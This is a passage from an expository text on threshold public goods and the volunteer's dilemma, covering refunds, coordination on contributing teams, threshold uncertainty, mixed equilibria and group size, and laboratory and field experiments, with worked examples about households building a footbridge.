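Dawes and colleagues concluded from three replications that the guarantee did no better than the standard game, while the fair-share rule did much better. Counting strict equilibria would suggest the opposite, because the guarantee removes the strict equilibrium in which nobody contributes. The fair-share rule leaves that equilibrium in place, since a lone contributor still loses $5.

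Dawes and colleagues explained that a guarantee undermines itself because, if it persuades people that others will contribute, it also persuades them that their own money isn't needed. In the version that needs five contributors, suppose a player thinks each of the other six will contribute with a probability of 60 per cent. Under the guarantee, she expects to gain $0.39 by contributing. If she raises her estimate to 80 per cent, she expects to lose $2.05. Under the fair-share rule, the same change turns an expected loss of $0.72 into an expected gain of $0.73, so greater confidence in the others gives her more reason to contribute. Participants' stated expectations of one another gave the explanation some support, but Dawes and colleagues thought it had to include motives as well as expectations.

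The results of the standard game support the same conclusion. A player who cares only about money should contribute $5 towards a $10 return only if she sees at least a 50 per cent chance that her contribution will decide whether the good is provided. If she thinks the other six decide independently and are all equally likely to contribute, that chance never exceeds 33 per cent. Yet between half and two-thirds of the players contributed. Some presumably wanted to help, or overestimated the chance that their contribution would be decisive.

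More people contributed when the group needed five contributors than when it needed three, but probably not enough to make success as likely. If the players decided independently at the observed rates, a group would reach three contributors about 79 per cent of the time and five about 51 per cent of the time. The guarantee would raise the chance of reaching five to about 53 per cent, and the fair-share rule would raise it to 99 per cent.

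Suleiman and Rapoport (1992), whose results Ledyard also reports, found this pattern when players could give part of their money. Each of five players had five units, and the group needed to contribute a total of 10, 15 or 20. As the requirement rose, average contributions rose from 53 to 66 to 73 per cent of the players' money, but the success rate fell from 85 to 80 to 39 per cent. Groups gave an average of 13.25 units when they needed 10, but only 18.25 when they needed 20.

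Other experiments have produced more favorable results for refunds. Ledyard reports that Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker found a significant effect, and List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) cite an experiment by Bagnoli and McKee (1991) that confirmed Bagnoli and Lipman's prediction of efficient provision. A player who can vary her contribution can respond to expected success by giving a bit less without dropping out, an option the seven players with $5 each did not have.

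### Who should take part

Refunds can give the households a reason to try, but they don't settle which three should take part. This is the same coordination problem as in the path example, and each household takes part in six of the ten efficient equilibria. The number of possible teams rises quickly in larger groups, reaching 184,756 if ten of twenty households must take part.

Dufwenberg and Patel's example is an email from a manager who needs exactly two employees to act as union representatives. An employee should volunteer if she expects exactly one colleague to do so, and not otherwise. Her colleagues are all trying to make the same guess.

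Talking can solve this problem, as with the fallen tree, because nobody gains by leaving an agreed team. Van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983) tested this in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*. Members of small groups could each contribute a fixed sum towards a cash good, which the group got only if a specified number contributed. Groups that could talk chose exactly the required number of contributors and named them. They got the good every time, with almost no waste. Among groups that could not talk, 35 per cent had too few contributors and slightly over half of the successful ones had too many, so fewer than a third had exactly the right number.

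Van de Kragt and colleagues call the team that a group names in this way a minimal contributing set. They attribute its success to "criticalness", meaning that every member knows that the good depends on her and that the other members know the same about themselves. Contributing is not a dominant strategy, because a contribution is wasted if another member defects, but each member has grounds to expect the others to be reasonable. Their data also suggested that naming a set made people feel less at risk and less torn about what they ought to do. The researchers expected unreasonable members to be a greater problem in larger groups.

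Communication has not always helped so clearly. Ledyard lists two other threshold experiments, by Chamberlin (1978) and by Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991), in which it had no discernible effect, and he considers the evidence for threshold goods mixed. Discussion helps more when the group agrees on who will contribute than when it produces only general goodwill, which may explain part of the difference.

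Friendship might take the place of an agreement. Dufwenberg and Patel looked at agents who like to repay kindness with kindness. This preference alone changes nothing in the game without refunds. The two households at home may feel grateful to the three at the stream, but joining them would neither improve the bridge nor shorten anyone's day. The result changes if extra helpers share the work, so that three days' labour divided among four households costs each of them 3 instead of 4. A purely selfish household would still stay home, since it would give up 3 and gain nothing, but a grateful one may join to reduce a friend's work.

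In the simplest case, a good needs two of three agents to contribute, and two of the three are close friends. If one friend and the outsider are contributing, the other friend joins to help. The outsider then leaves because she is no longer needed, so the two friends are the only team that lasts. This solution depends on everyone knowing who is friends with whom, and more complicated networks can have several stable teams or none.

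### Teams that form and fall apart

Another way to choose among equilibria is to ask which would last if people occasionally made mistakes. Myatt and Wallace (2008), in *When does one bad apple spoil the barrel?*, study groups whose members revise their choices from time to time. Members usually choose the action with the highest payoff, given what the others are doing, and are less likely to make a mistake when they would lose more by it. A run of mistakes can break up a successful team or assemble a new one, so the group moves back and forth between success and failure. In the long run, it spends most of its time in the equilibrium that is harder to leave.

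Suppose the footbridge needs rebuilding every year. A team of three breaks up if one member stays at home by mistake, at a loss of 6, since the other two then have no reason to come. Without refunds, a new team forms only after two households contribute by mistake, each at a loss of 4, and a third then joins willingly. In the standard logit model of mistakes, a sequence of mistakes is less likely the larger its total loss, which is 6 for a breakup and 8 for a new team. Teams therefore collapse more easily than they form, and over many years the households mostly have no bridge.

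In general, the team prevails when v − c exceeds (k − 1)c, or equivalently when v exceeds kc, so one household's benefit has to cover the whole team's costs. Efficiency requires only that the combined benefits of all n households cover them. The potential function from the previous game gives the same condition. It equals v − kc with a team of k in place and 0 when nobody contributes, and the long-run outcome tends to be the state with the higher potential. For the bridge, the team prevails when the cost is below about 3.3. A subsidy that lowers the cost from 4 to 3 therefore changes which pure equilibrium lasts, although the set of pure equilibria stays the same. Refunds help the team even more, because households then lose nothing when they mistakenly try to start one.

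Myatt and Wallace found that long-run success also depends on how costs and benefits are paired across players, and that adding one player can destabilise a group that was succeeding. Suppose the cost is 3, so that the original five households usually have a bridge, and a sixth arrives whose day of work costs only 1 but who gains only 2 from the bridge. Sooner or later the newcomer works by mistake when it isn't needed, and loses 1. One of the regular workers then stays at home. The bridge now depends on the newcomer, who loses only 1 by staying away. These two mistakes lose 2 in total, whereas breaking up the original team took a mistake that lost 7. The newcomer also makes it easier to start again, with mistakes that lose 4 instead of 6, but this is still more than the 2 needed to break up the team, so the long-run outcome switches to no bridge.

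When one participant is enough, the same approach selects a particular volunteer, and Myatt and Wallace show in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma* that this need not be the person with the lowest cost. These results apply to groups that revise their choices repeatedly while mistakes become very rare. They are of little help in predicting who turns out on a single Saturday, which depends on whom each household expects to see at the stream.

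### When nobody knows how many are needed

Agents may not know how many participants are needed. The households may be unsure how heavy the beam is, residents who petition for a traffic signal seldom know how many signatures the council wants, and people plotting a coup can't be sure how large their faction must be. Let f(s) be the probability that the threshold is exactly s. The s-th participant is pivotal only in that case, so the expected added benefit is v times f(s). An agent who cares about expected payoffs should participate when f(s), the chance of being pivotal, exceeds c/v. The test is otherwise the same as for goods that grow with each participant.

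If the threshold is certainly 3, the third household adds 10 and the others add nothing. If it is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4, the second, third and fourth households each add 3.3. If it is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5, each of the five adds 2. The table gives the largest number of participants in a pure equilibrium:

| Cost of a day | Threshold is 3 | Threshold is 2, 3 or 4 | Threshold is 1 to 5 |
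|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

At a cost of 4, a little uncertainty about the threshold ends all participation, because no household has a large enough chance of being the one whose help gets the beam off the ground. At a cost of 1.5, more uncertainty leads more households to help, because a fourth or fifth helper, who was useless when everybody knew the threshold, now has a fair chance of being needed.

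McBride (2004) proves in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* that this pattern holds for a broad class of single-peaked distributions. Spreading out the possible thresholds lowers the peak and raises the tails. If the good is valuable relative to the cost, agents will participate even at the low probabilities in the tails, so the equilibrium number of participants rises. If it isn't, even the peak may be too low to make participating worthwhile, and participation falls.

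Higher participation doesn't necessarily make the group better off. At a cost of 1.5, the households get their bridge either way, but they spend five days on it instead of three, and the total falls from 45.5 to 42.5. The loss is much larger at a cost of 4 with a threshold of 2, 3 or 4. Four households could guarantee the bridge and leave the group with a total of 34, but in equilibrium no household goes. Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, found a similar problem for goods whose cost is uncertain when agents decide what to give. With enough uncertainty, every equilibrium can provide too little, and for some distributions even the slightest uncertainty is enough.

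McBride tested the prediction with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In most sessions they played 30 rounds in groups of five, with new groups each round. Each player had one token to keep or spend, and the good was worth either 3 or 6 tokens to everyone in the group. With a value of 3, the theory predicts three contributors when the threshold is certainly 3, but none when it could be anything from 1 to 5. With a value of 6, it predicts three contributors when the threshold is certainly 3, four when it could be anything from 2 to 4, and five when it could be anything from 1 to 5.

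Contributions often, but not always, moved in the predicted direction. McBride reviews several earlier experiments which found that uncertainty reduces contributions. One by Suleiman, Budescu and Rapoport (2001) found that uncertainty could raise contributions when the average threshold was low and reduce them when it was high. None of these experiments varied the value of the good, so they could not show whether the effect reverses when the good is worth more.

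Before each choice, McBride's players also estimated how likely it was that none, one, two, three or all four of the others would spend their tokens, and they earned more for accurate estimates. McBride used these estimates to calculate each player's perceived chance of being pivotal. Players were more likely to contribute when this chance was higher, but they did not follow the rule of contributing whenever it exceeded c/v.

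## Random participation and the size of the group

Suppose the five households can't discuss which three of them should build the footbridge, and no household is an obvious choice to go or stay home. There is then no reason to predict that Ada goes and Ben doesn't, so game theorists look for a *symmetric equilibrium*, in which all agents follow the same strategy. If the group needs some of its members but not all, every pure equilibrium that provides the good has some agents participating and others not. A symmetric equilibrium that provides the good must therefore be mixed, with each agent participating with the same probability p.

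Ada's choice can be random from Ben's point of view even if she doesn't toss a coin. It may depend on how she slept or what else came up that morning, and if Ben can't observe these things, he knows only that she will participate with some probability. An agent's choice can vary in this way only if participating and staying out give it the same expected payoff, and that condition determines p.

### When one volunteer is enough

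Suppose the drain beside the path is blocked, and the council will clear it if one household spends a morning reporting it. Each of n households gains v = 10 from a clear drain, and reporting it costs that household c = 5. A second report adds nothing. This is a threshold game with k = 1, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma.

A household that reports the drain gets v − c for certain. A household that doesn't gets v unless all n − 1 others also stay out, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. It is indifferent when

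v − c = v[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹].

This simplifies to (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/v, and so

p = 1 − (c/v)^(1/(n−1)).

Each household's probability of taking part, p, falls as the cost rises and as the group grows. *Let George Do It* describes two opposing effects of group size. One costly action can serve a group of any size, which favours large groups, but each member of a large group has more people to leave the job to. In the symmetric equilibrium the second effect is stronger. The chance that all the *other* households stay out is c/v whatever the size of the group, because only then is a household indifferent between taking part and staying out. The drain stays blocked if every household stays out, so the chance of failure is (c/v)(1 − p), or (c/v)^(n/(n−1)). As n grows, 1 − p approaches 1 and the chance of failure rises towards c/v.

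| Households | Chance that each one reports | Expected number of reports | Chance of a clear drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 75% |
| 3 | 29% | 0.88 | 65% |
| 5 | 16% | 0.80 | 58% |
| 10 | 7% | 0.74 | 54% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.70 | 50.3% |

Each household's expected payoff is still 5 in a group of any size, since it could always secure 5 by reporting. The gain that the group misses grows with its size. Ten households expect a total of 50, but would have 95 if exactly one of them reported.

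A group does better if everybody knows that most of its members won't take part. Suppose everybody knows that 98 of a hundred households never deal with the council. The other two play the two-household game, and the council clears the drain 75 per cent of the time instead of 50. None of the 98 wants to report, because reporting is worthwhile only if the chance that nobody else will report exceeds c/v, which is 50 per cent, and that chance is only 25 per cent.

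### When the good needs a team

If k is more than 1, an agent is pivotal when exactly k − 1 of the n − 1 others participate. When each of them participates with probability p, the chance of this is

C(n − 1, k − 1) pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 agents from n − 1. Participating gains v with this probability and always costs c, so in a mixed symmetric equilibrium the chance of being pivotal must equal c/v.

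When k = 1, the game is again the volunteer's dilemma. The chance of being pivotal then falls steadily as p rises, so only one value of p satisfies the condition. With a larger k, the chance is zero when p is 0 or 1, because a household's day is wasted if nobody else comes and unnecessary if everybody does. The chance peaks at p = (k − 1)/(n − 1), where the expected number of other participants is k − 1.

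For the footbridge, with k = 3 and n = 5, the chance of being pivotal is 6p²(1 − p)², which peaks at 37.5 per cent when p = ½. If a day costs 4 and the benefit is 10, that chance must be at least 40 per cent for a household to gain from taking part. So if the five households cannot assign roles, the only symmetric equilibrium is for all of them to stay at home, even though there are ten pure equilibria at the same cost in which the bridge gets built. At a cost of 3, there is a symmetric equilibrium in which each household turns out with probability 0.66 and the bridge gets built 78 per cent of the time.

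Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, illustrate the condition with k = 2, n = 4 and c/v = 0.2. Suppose a fallen tree takes two of four households to move, each household gains 10 when it is gone, and helping costs 2. The condition is

3p(1 − p)² = 0.2,

which has two solutions, at about 0.08 and 0.69. Nobody participating is a third symmetric equilibrium, because no household can move the tree alone. At 0.69, the tree goes 91 per cent of the time and each household expects 7.7. At 0.08 it goes 3 per cent of the time and each household expects less than 0.2.

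The lower solution is unstable and forms a tipping point between the other two equilibria. If each household turned out with a probability of 10 per cent instead of 8, the chance of being pivotal would be 24 per cent, above the 20 per cent needed to make helping worthwhile. Households that reconsidered would then turn out more often, and participation would climb to 0.69. If each turned out with a probability of 5 per cent, the chance of being pivotal would be under 14 per cent and participation would fall to zero. The solution at 0.69 is stable. If participation rises to 0.8, the chance of being pivotal drops below 10 per cent and some households stay at home again.

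Nöldeke and Peña base their main results on the upper solution, which they call the maximal equilibrium. It gives every agent the highest payoff of the three, so it is the best a group can do without assigning roles. A group may not reach this equilibrium, because it may start below the tipping point.

#### The critical cost

In the tree example, the chance of being pivotal peaks at p = ⅓, where it is 4/9, or about 0.44. If c/v is higher than 4/9, no value of p satisfies the condition and only non-participation remains. As c/v rises towards 4/9, the two solutions for p move closer together and meet at ⅓.

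In the maximal equilibrium, the chance that the footbridge is built is 97 per cent when a day costs 1, 78 per cent when it costs 3 and 50 per cent at the critical cost of 3.75. Above that cost, the chance is zero. A subsidy that cuts the cost from 4 to 3 therefore raises the chance from zero to 78 per cent, and further cuts raise it more. In the pure equilibria, by contrast, a subsidy made no difference when the cost was between 0 and 10.

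Refunds also matter more here than in the pure equilibria. Nöldeke and Peña note that the game with refunds has exactly one symmetric equilibrium with participation at any cost below v. A participant pays only if the good is provided, so the chance of being pivotal has to equal c/v times the chance that at least k − 1 others participate. For the footbridge at a cost of 4, each household participates with probability 0.62, and the chance of a bridge is 71 per cent, compared with zero without refunds.

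### Adding agents

What happens if more households move in, while the tree still takes two people to move, helping still costs 2 and each household still gains 10? Nöldeke and Peña prove that in the maximal equilibrium the probability of participating, each agent's expected payoff and the chance of provision all fall with every agent added. This holds for any k above 1, for as long as the equilibrium exists. For the tree the numbers are:

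| Households | Chance that each one helps | Expected number of helpers | Chance that the tree is moved | Payoff to each household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 2.66 | 96% | 7.9 |
| 4 | 69% | 2.76 | 91% | 7.7 |
| 10 | 27% | 2.67 | 79% | 7.4 |
| 100 | 2.6% | 2.56 | 73% | 7.2 |

More households means more potential helpers, but each one is less likely to help. The second effect is always stronger, so payoffs fall, although this is the hardest part of the proof. The case k = 2 has a shorter explanation. A household that stays at home gets its 10 if at least two others come, and because households are indifferent between staying at home and helping, they expect the same payoff from helping. A household that stays at home misses out if only one other household comes or if none does. The chance that exactly one comes has to stay at 20 per cent to keep households indifferent, but the chance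 that none comes grows from 3 per cent with four households to 6 per cent with ten and nearly 8 per cent with a hundred.

#### The critical group size

The peak chance of being pivotal also falls as the group grows, so adding members can eliminate the symmetric equilibrium. For the footbridge, the peak is 37.5 per cent with five households and 34.6 per cent with six. If a day costs 3.6, five households have a symmetric equilibrium in which the bridge may be built, but six do not.

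In an example from Nöldeke and Peña with k = 6 and c/v = 0.2, symmetric participation is possible with at most 22 agents. The chance that the good is provided falls gradually from 97 per cent with seven agents to about 47 per cent with 22, then drops to zero with 23, when nobody participates.

Some groups never reach such a limit, because the peak doesn't fall all the way to zero. In very large groups it approaches 37 per cent for k = 2, 27 per cent for k = 3 and 18 per cent for k = 6. If c/v is no higher than the figure for its k, participation survives in a group of any size. Each agent's probability of participating goes to zero, but the expected number of participants does not. The number who turn up comes to follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how many of a great many independent, unlikely events occur. Its mean μ is the larger solution of

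μᵏ⁻¹e^(−μ)/(k − 1)! = c/v.

For the tree, the expected number of helpers, μ, is 2.54, and the chance of at least two helpers is 72 per cent. That chance would be nearly as high with a million households as with a hundred. Palfrey and Rosenthal had suggested in 1984 that mixed equilibria seem to disappear in large populations. Each agent's probability of participating does shrink toward zero, but if costs are low enough, the good still has a fair chance of being provided.

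#### A correction

These results contradict two claims that the economists Hindriks and Pancs made in 2002. The first was that a larger group might be either more or less likely to get the good. They had identified the two opposing effects but had not worked out which was stronger. In the maximal equilibrium, the chance of getting the good always falls as the group grows. For the lower, unstable solution, Nöldeke and Peña checked numerical examples and found that the chance can rise or fall, so the earlier claim holds in that case.

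Nöldeke and Peña show that in large groups the expected number of participants rises as the group grows if the cost is low enough, which for k = 2 means a c/v below about 0.11. This contradicts the second claim, that the number falls whatever the cost. Hindriks and Pancs had used the Poisson distribution as if it were exact for large finite groups. The error is small, but so is the effect of adding one agent, so the error can reverse the sign of the calculated effect.

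When helping costs little, a larger group can therefore have more helpers on average and still get the good less often. If helping with the tree costs 0.5 instead of 2, the expected number of helpers is 3.4 in a group of four and 4.5 in a very large group, but the chance of moving the tree falls from 99 to 94 per cent. In the group of four, three or four households nearly always come. In the large group the number varies much more, and sometimes only one household comes, or none.

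### How much of this is Olson's effect

Nöldeke and Peña see the fall in payoffs as confirming Olson's maxim that larger groups do less to further their common interests. They link the fall in the chance of provision to his remark that a larger group is less likely to obtain even a minimal amount of a collective good.

Larger groups do worse here because each household is less likely to make the difference, not because its share of the gain shrinks, which is the mechanism Olson put first. Every household gains 10 from a cleared path however many others use it. The number of helpers needed, k, is also fixed, so a group of a thousand still needs only two. This assumption favors large groups, because if k grew in proportion to the group, symmetric participation would always end at some finite group size.

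How much worse larger groups do depends on the measure. Each household's payoff falls from 7.7 with four households to 7.4 with ten, but the group's total rises from 31 to 74. The total is highest when exactly two households help, and the shortfall from that maximum grows from about 5 to 22, or from 1.3 to 2.2 per household. So Olson's claim that larger groups fall further short of the optimum holds. In the volunteer's dilemma, the payoff per member doesn't fall as the group grows.

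The result also depends on which equilibrium the group is in. At the lower solution, payoffs rise with group size, and in the pure equilibria, exactly k agents participate whatever the group's size. The decline occurs only in groups that can't assign roles, so it applies to large groups in general only to the extent that they find assigning roles harder. Olson's third reason, that the costs of organising rise with size, makes this plausible, but it is a separate assumption.

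### Experiments with groups of different sizes

Psychologists tested the effect of group size before economists had a model of it. In 1968, Darley and Latané staged an emergency and found that a person was less likely to report it when more bystanders seemed to be present. Kopányi-Peuker (2018) points out in *Yes, I'll do it* that each group contained only one real subject, so the experiment measured how often individuals helped but could not show whether larger groups were less likely to produce a helper. The theory and the later evidence disagree about these two quantities.

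In 1995 the sociologist Axel Franzen ran a volunteer's dilemma with c/v = 0.5 and groups of 2 to 101. The 203 participants made their decisions in a questionnaire, and Franzen sorted them into groups and paid them afterwards. Holt, in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior*, gives the results, which appear here beside the symmetric equilibrium:

| Group size | Volunteers, predicted | Volunteers, observed | No volunteer, predicted | No volunteer, from observed rates |
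|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 25% | 12% |
| 3 | 29% | 58% | 35% | 7% |
| 5 | 16% | 43% | 42% | 6% |
| 7 | 11% | 25% | 45% | 13% |
| 9 | 8% | 35% | 46% | 2% |
| 21 | 3% | 30% | 48% | 0% |
| 51 | 1% | 20% | 49% | 0% |
| 101 | 0.7% | 35% | 50% | 0% |

People volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but only up to about seven members. Beyond that size, the rate varied between 20 and 35 per cent. With about 25 people for each group size, that variation could easily be chance, but the gap between 35 per cent and the predicted 0.7 per cent is too large to be.

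Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested the game in the laboratory with groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Players repeated it 20 times so that they could learn. Everyone received 1 if somebody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2, so c/v was 0.25. Volunteer rates again fell as groups grew. Outcomes with no volunteer became rarer in larger groups, although in the symmetric equilibrium they should become more common.

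Goeree and colleagues explain this with a *quantal response equilibrium*. As in Myatt and Wallace's model of teams, players sometimes make mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer. Here each player also takes account of the others' mistakes. One parameter measures how sharply choices respond to payoffs. *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, a textbook chapter, re-estimates the model from the same data and obtains almost identical results. The rates it fits are below, with the chance of no volunteer that follows if players decide independently:

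| Group size | Volunteers, Nash | Volunteers, quantal response | No volunteer, Nash | No volunteer, quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 12% | 12% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Mistakes move the volunteering rates towards one half, so people volunteer less often than predicted in pairs and more often than predicted in groups of twelve. Holt describes a classroom game with the same effect, in which players in pairs were predicted to volunteer 80 per cent of the time but mostly did so between 50 and 70 per cent of the time.

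Large groups nearly always find a volunteer because a needless volunteer never loses more than c. At the estimated parameter, a player who was certain that somebody else would volunteer would still volunteer about 10 per cent of the time, so a hundred such players would almost never all stay out. In Nash equilibrium there is no such minimum rate, so the chance of failure keeps rising as the group grows. Individual players differed from one another more than the one-parameter model allows, and Goeree and colleagues added versions in which some people enjoy volunteering or dislike doing so when somebody else has.

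#### A single decision in large groups

Repetition could let players settle into roles. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game only once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was 10 euros, and the cost of contributing was 5 or 8 euros.

| Group size | Volunteers at a cost of 5 | Volunteers at a cost of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 20% |
| 15 | 20% | 11% |
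| 39 | 23% | 23% |
| about 100 | 21% | 18% |

In groups of three at the lower cost, the volunteer rate almost exactly matched the equilibrium prediction. In the other conditions, people volunteered more often than predicted, though the difference was not statistically significant for groups of 39. The rate did not fall steadily as groups got larger. The higher cost clearly reduced volunteering only in groups of three, where 67 per cent of groups succeeded at a cost of 5 and 41 per cent at a cost of 8. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer.

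Most of the extra volunteers were wasted, but groups lost little from this compared with what they would have lost by failing. At the higher cost, groups of 15 earned more than four times what the symmetric equilibrium predicts, and 96 per cent of what they would have earned with exactly one volunteer. The evidence for the largest sizes is limited, because there was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost.

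#### Volunteering at work

In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) studied more than 2,000 workers on a German online job site. The workers first rated 30 user comments for hate speech, for 0.90 euros. They then learned that everyone in their team would earn a further 0.90 euros if at least one member volunteered to rate another 30. Teams had 3, 30 or 300 members. Between 51 and 55 per cent of workers volunteered, with no significant difference between team sizes, so a team of 300 had more than 150 volunteers when it needed only one. A replication with 2,733 people found nearly the same rates.

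When asked afterwards, 93 per cent of the workers remembered the size of their team. They also responded to incentives. In comparison groups where a worker's bonus didn't depend on anyone else, 68 per cent took on the second round for 0.90 euros and only 27 per cent did so for nothing.

The workers did underestimate one another. In teams of 300, they put the chance that somebody else would volunteer at 71 per cent on average, when it was practically certain. But this pessimism doesn't help to explain the high rates of volunteering, because a worker who thought the chance was ten percentage points higher was about five points *more* likely to volunteer. Hillenbrand and colleagues interpret this as conditional volunteering, much like conditional cooperation in linear games, where people don't want to shirk while others help. Since the beliefs weren't randomly assigned, people who had decided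 to volunteer may also have assumed that others were like them.

Hillenbrand and colleagues suspected that the work's purpose mattered, because the ratings would be used in research on hate speech. In a follow-up with 338 people, they told some workers that nobody would use the second round of ratings. Among these workers, volunteering fell from 72 per cent in teams of three to 55 per cent in teams of 30. Among workers who believed the ratings would be useful, it fell from 73 to 64 per cent, which was not a significant difference. The explanation is reasonable, but it is hard to distinguish a 17-point fall from a 9-point one with 338 people spread over four conditions.

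In all of these experiments, one volunteer was enough to provide the good. When a good needs several volunteers, the theory predicts that participation can collapse at a critical group size, but Kopányi-Peuker describes the evidence on group size for such goods as scarce. The experiments in one general survey of threshold goods used groups of at most ten people. In 1993, Murnighan and colleagues asked students, who knew that nobody would be paid, about hypothetical scenarios. More students volunteered when the group needed more volunteers, but the effect of group size varied across scenarios.

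## Unequal costs that everyone knows

When a day's work costs every household the same, Ada can't tell from the payoffs whether she or Ben will do it. In most groups, the costs differ. One household owns a wheelbarrow and has its Saturdays free, while another would lose a day's pay. Suppose each household has its own participation cost, cᵢ, and everyone knows all the costs.

Participation by exactly s households is now a pure equilibrium if and only if each participant's own cost is at most the added benefit a(s) and every other household's cost is at least a(s + 1).

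### Wide gaps and narrow gaps

On the path, successive participants still add 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1 to everyone's benefit. Suppose the five households have costs of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. In the only pure equilibrium, the two households with the lowest costs work and the other three rest. Neither worker would leave, because the second participant adds 5, and none of the others would join, because a third would add only 3. If a different pair worked, a household with a cost of 1 or 2 would be resting and would join. If fewer than two worked, some household with a cost below 5 would join. If three or more worked, at least one would have a cost of 4 or higher and would leave, because its work would add at most 3.

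Now suppose the costs are 3.5, 4, 4.5, 4.8 and 5. They all lie between 3 and 5, so with two households at work, no worker gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Any two households can therefore form an equilibrium, including the two with the highest costs. The household with a cost of 3.5 could do the work at a lower cost than either of them, but joining as a third participant would bring it a benefit of only 3. There are ten equilibria, just as there are when all five costs are equal.

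With s households at work, a higher-cost household can work while a lower-cost one rests only if the higher cost is at most a(s) and the lower cost is at least a(s + 1). The gap between their costs therefore cannot exceed a(s) − a(s + 1), the drop in added benefit from one participant to the next. With two at work on the path, that drop is 2. If the gap is wider than 2, the higher-cost household cannot work in place of the lower-cost one. If it is narrower and both costs lie between 3 and 5, either household could be the one that works. In the linear game there is no drop, so a higher-cost household never works in place of a lower-cost one. For the footbridge, the third participant adds 10 and the fourth adds nothing, so a cost gap below 10 is not enough to determine which household works.

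The group loses little if the wrong pair works on the path, because two days' work costs 9.8 instead of 7.5, compared with a group total of about 57. The loss can be much larger at the stream. If three households have a cost of 1 and two have a cost of 9, the team of three can include both high-cost households, which leaves the group with 31 instead of 47.

### The same average cost, spread differently

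When each additional participant adds less benefit than the one before, the number of participating households can be found by ranking their costs from lowest to highest and comparing the kth cost with the benefit added by the kth participant. The number of participants is the largest k at which the cost does not exceed the added benefit. Apart from ties, every pure equilibrium has this number of participants, even when the costs don't determine which households participate.

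| Rank | Added benefit | Wide gaps | Narrow gaps | Equal costs of 9 | Average of 9, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 3.5 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 4.8 | 9 | 14 |
| 5 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| **Participants** | | **2** | **2** | **0** | **2** |

The last two groups have the same average cost. When every household has a cost of 9, nobody works and the group's total is 0. When the costs are 1, 4, 12, 14 and 14, the two households with the lowest costs work and the total is 60. It would reach its maximum of 63 if a third household also worked.

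Spreading costs out can also reduce participation. If all five costs are 0.9, everybody works. Four costs of 0.5 and one of 2.5 have the same average, but the household with a cost of 2.5 stays at home. Participation depends on the cost of the household next in line, and a wider spread tends to lower the costs at the front of the line and raise those at the back.

#### Privileged groups

Wikisum's *Olson*, a set of graduate students' notes on *The Logic of Collective Action*, defines Olson's term "privileged group" as a group whose members would gain more from the good than it would cost them to provide it alone. One such member is enough for some of the good to be provided. The household with a cost of 1 gains 8 from its own day on the path, so its group is privileged, while the group with five costs of 9 is not. Costs don't have to be unequal, since a group of five households with costs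 of 6 would also be privileged. But if a group's average cost is too high, it can be privileged only if some member's cost is far enough below the average.

Differences in benefit have the same effect as differences in cost. If Ada gains twice as much as Ben from every repair, she behaves as if she had his benefits and half her own cost, because halving all her payoffs does not change which choice is better. In Olson's account, which focuses on benefits, the member who wants the good most provides some of it alone, and the others, who receive the same amount without contributing, then have no reason to add to it. He called this the "exploitation of the great by the small" and saw it in military alliances, cartels and cities made up of municipalities of very different sizes.

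Something similar happens with the path. In the group whose two lowest costs are 1 and 4, the two workers end with 12 and 9, while the three households with the highest costs end with 13 each. The workers can't do much about it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a subgroup that gains from the good even when it bears the full cost would harm itself if it stopped work to punish the free riders.

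#### When the third household matters

The footbridge needs three households to take part and gives each of the five a benefit of 10. If every cost is 8, any three households taking part is an equilibrium, and so is nobody taking part. If the costs are 2, 2, 12, 12 and 12, the average is still 8, but only two households have a cost below 10. Any team of three would include a household paying 12 for a benefit of 10, so the only pure equilibrium is the one without a bridge.

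The bridge has become cheaper to build. The three lowest-cost households would spend a total of 16 instead of 24, and the group's total payoff would be 34 instead of 26. Paying one of the high-cost households slightly more than 2 would make a team possible, and the two low-cost households could easily afford it. Subsidizing the low-cost households would achieve nothing, since they are already willing to join a team that has a third member.

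A good that needs three participants can be provided only if the third-lowest cost is no higher than the benefit. If one participant is enough, only the lowest cost has to meet this condition, and a group where it does is called privileged. Unequal costs therefore tend to make a good easier to provide when it needs few participants and harder when it needs nearly everyone.

### When benefits differ in shape

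Unequal costs never remove all the pure equilibria as long as the agents share a benefit function, because the potential function still works. The trouble starts when added benefits rise for one agent and fall for another, as in the earlier example in which Ada and Ben kept reversing each other's choices. Ada gained 5 and then 1, Ben gained 1 and then 5, and each had a cost of 3. These are their payoffs, with Ada's first:

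| | Ben participates | Ben stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada participates** | 3, 3 | 2, 1 |
| **Ada stays out** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

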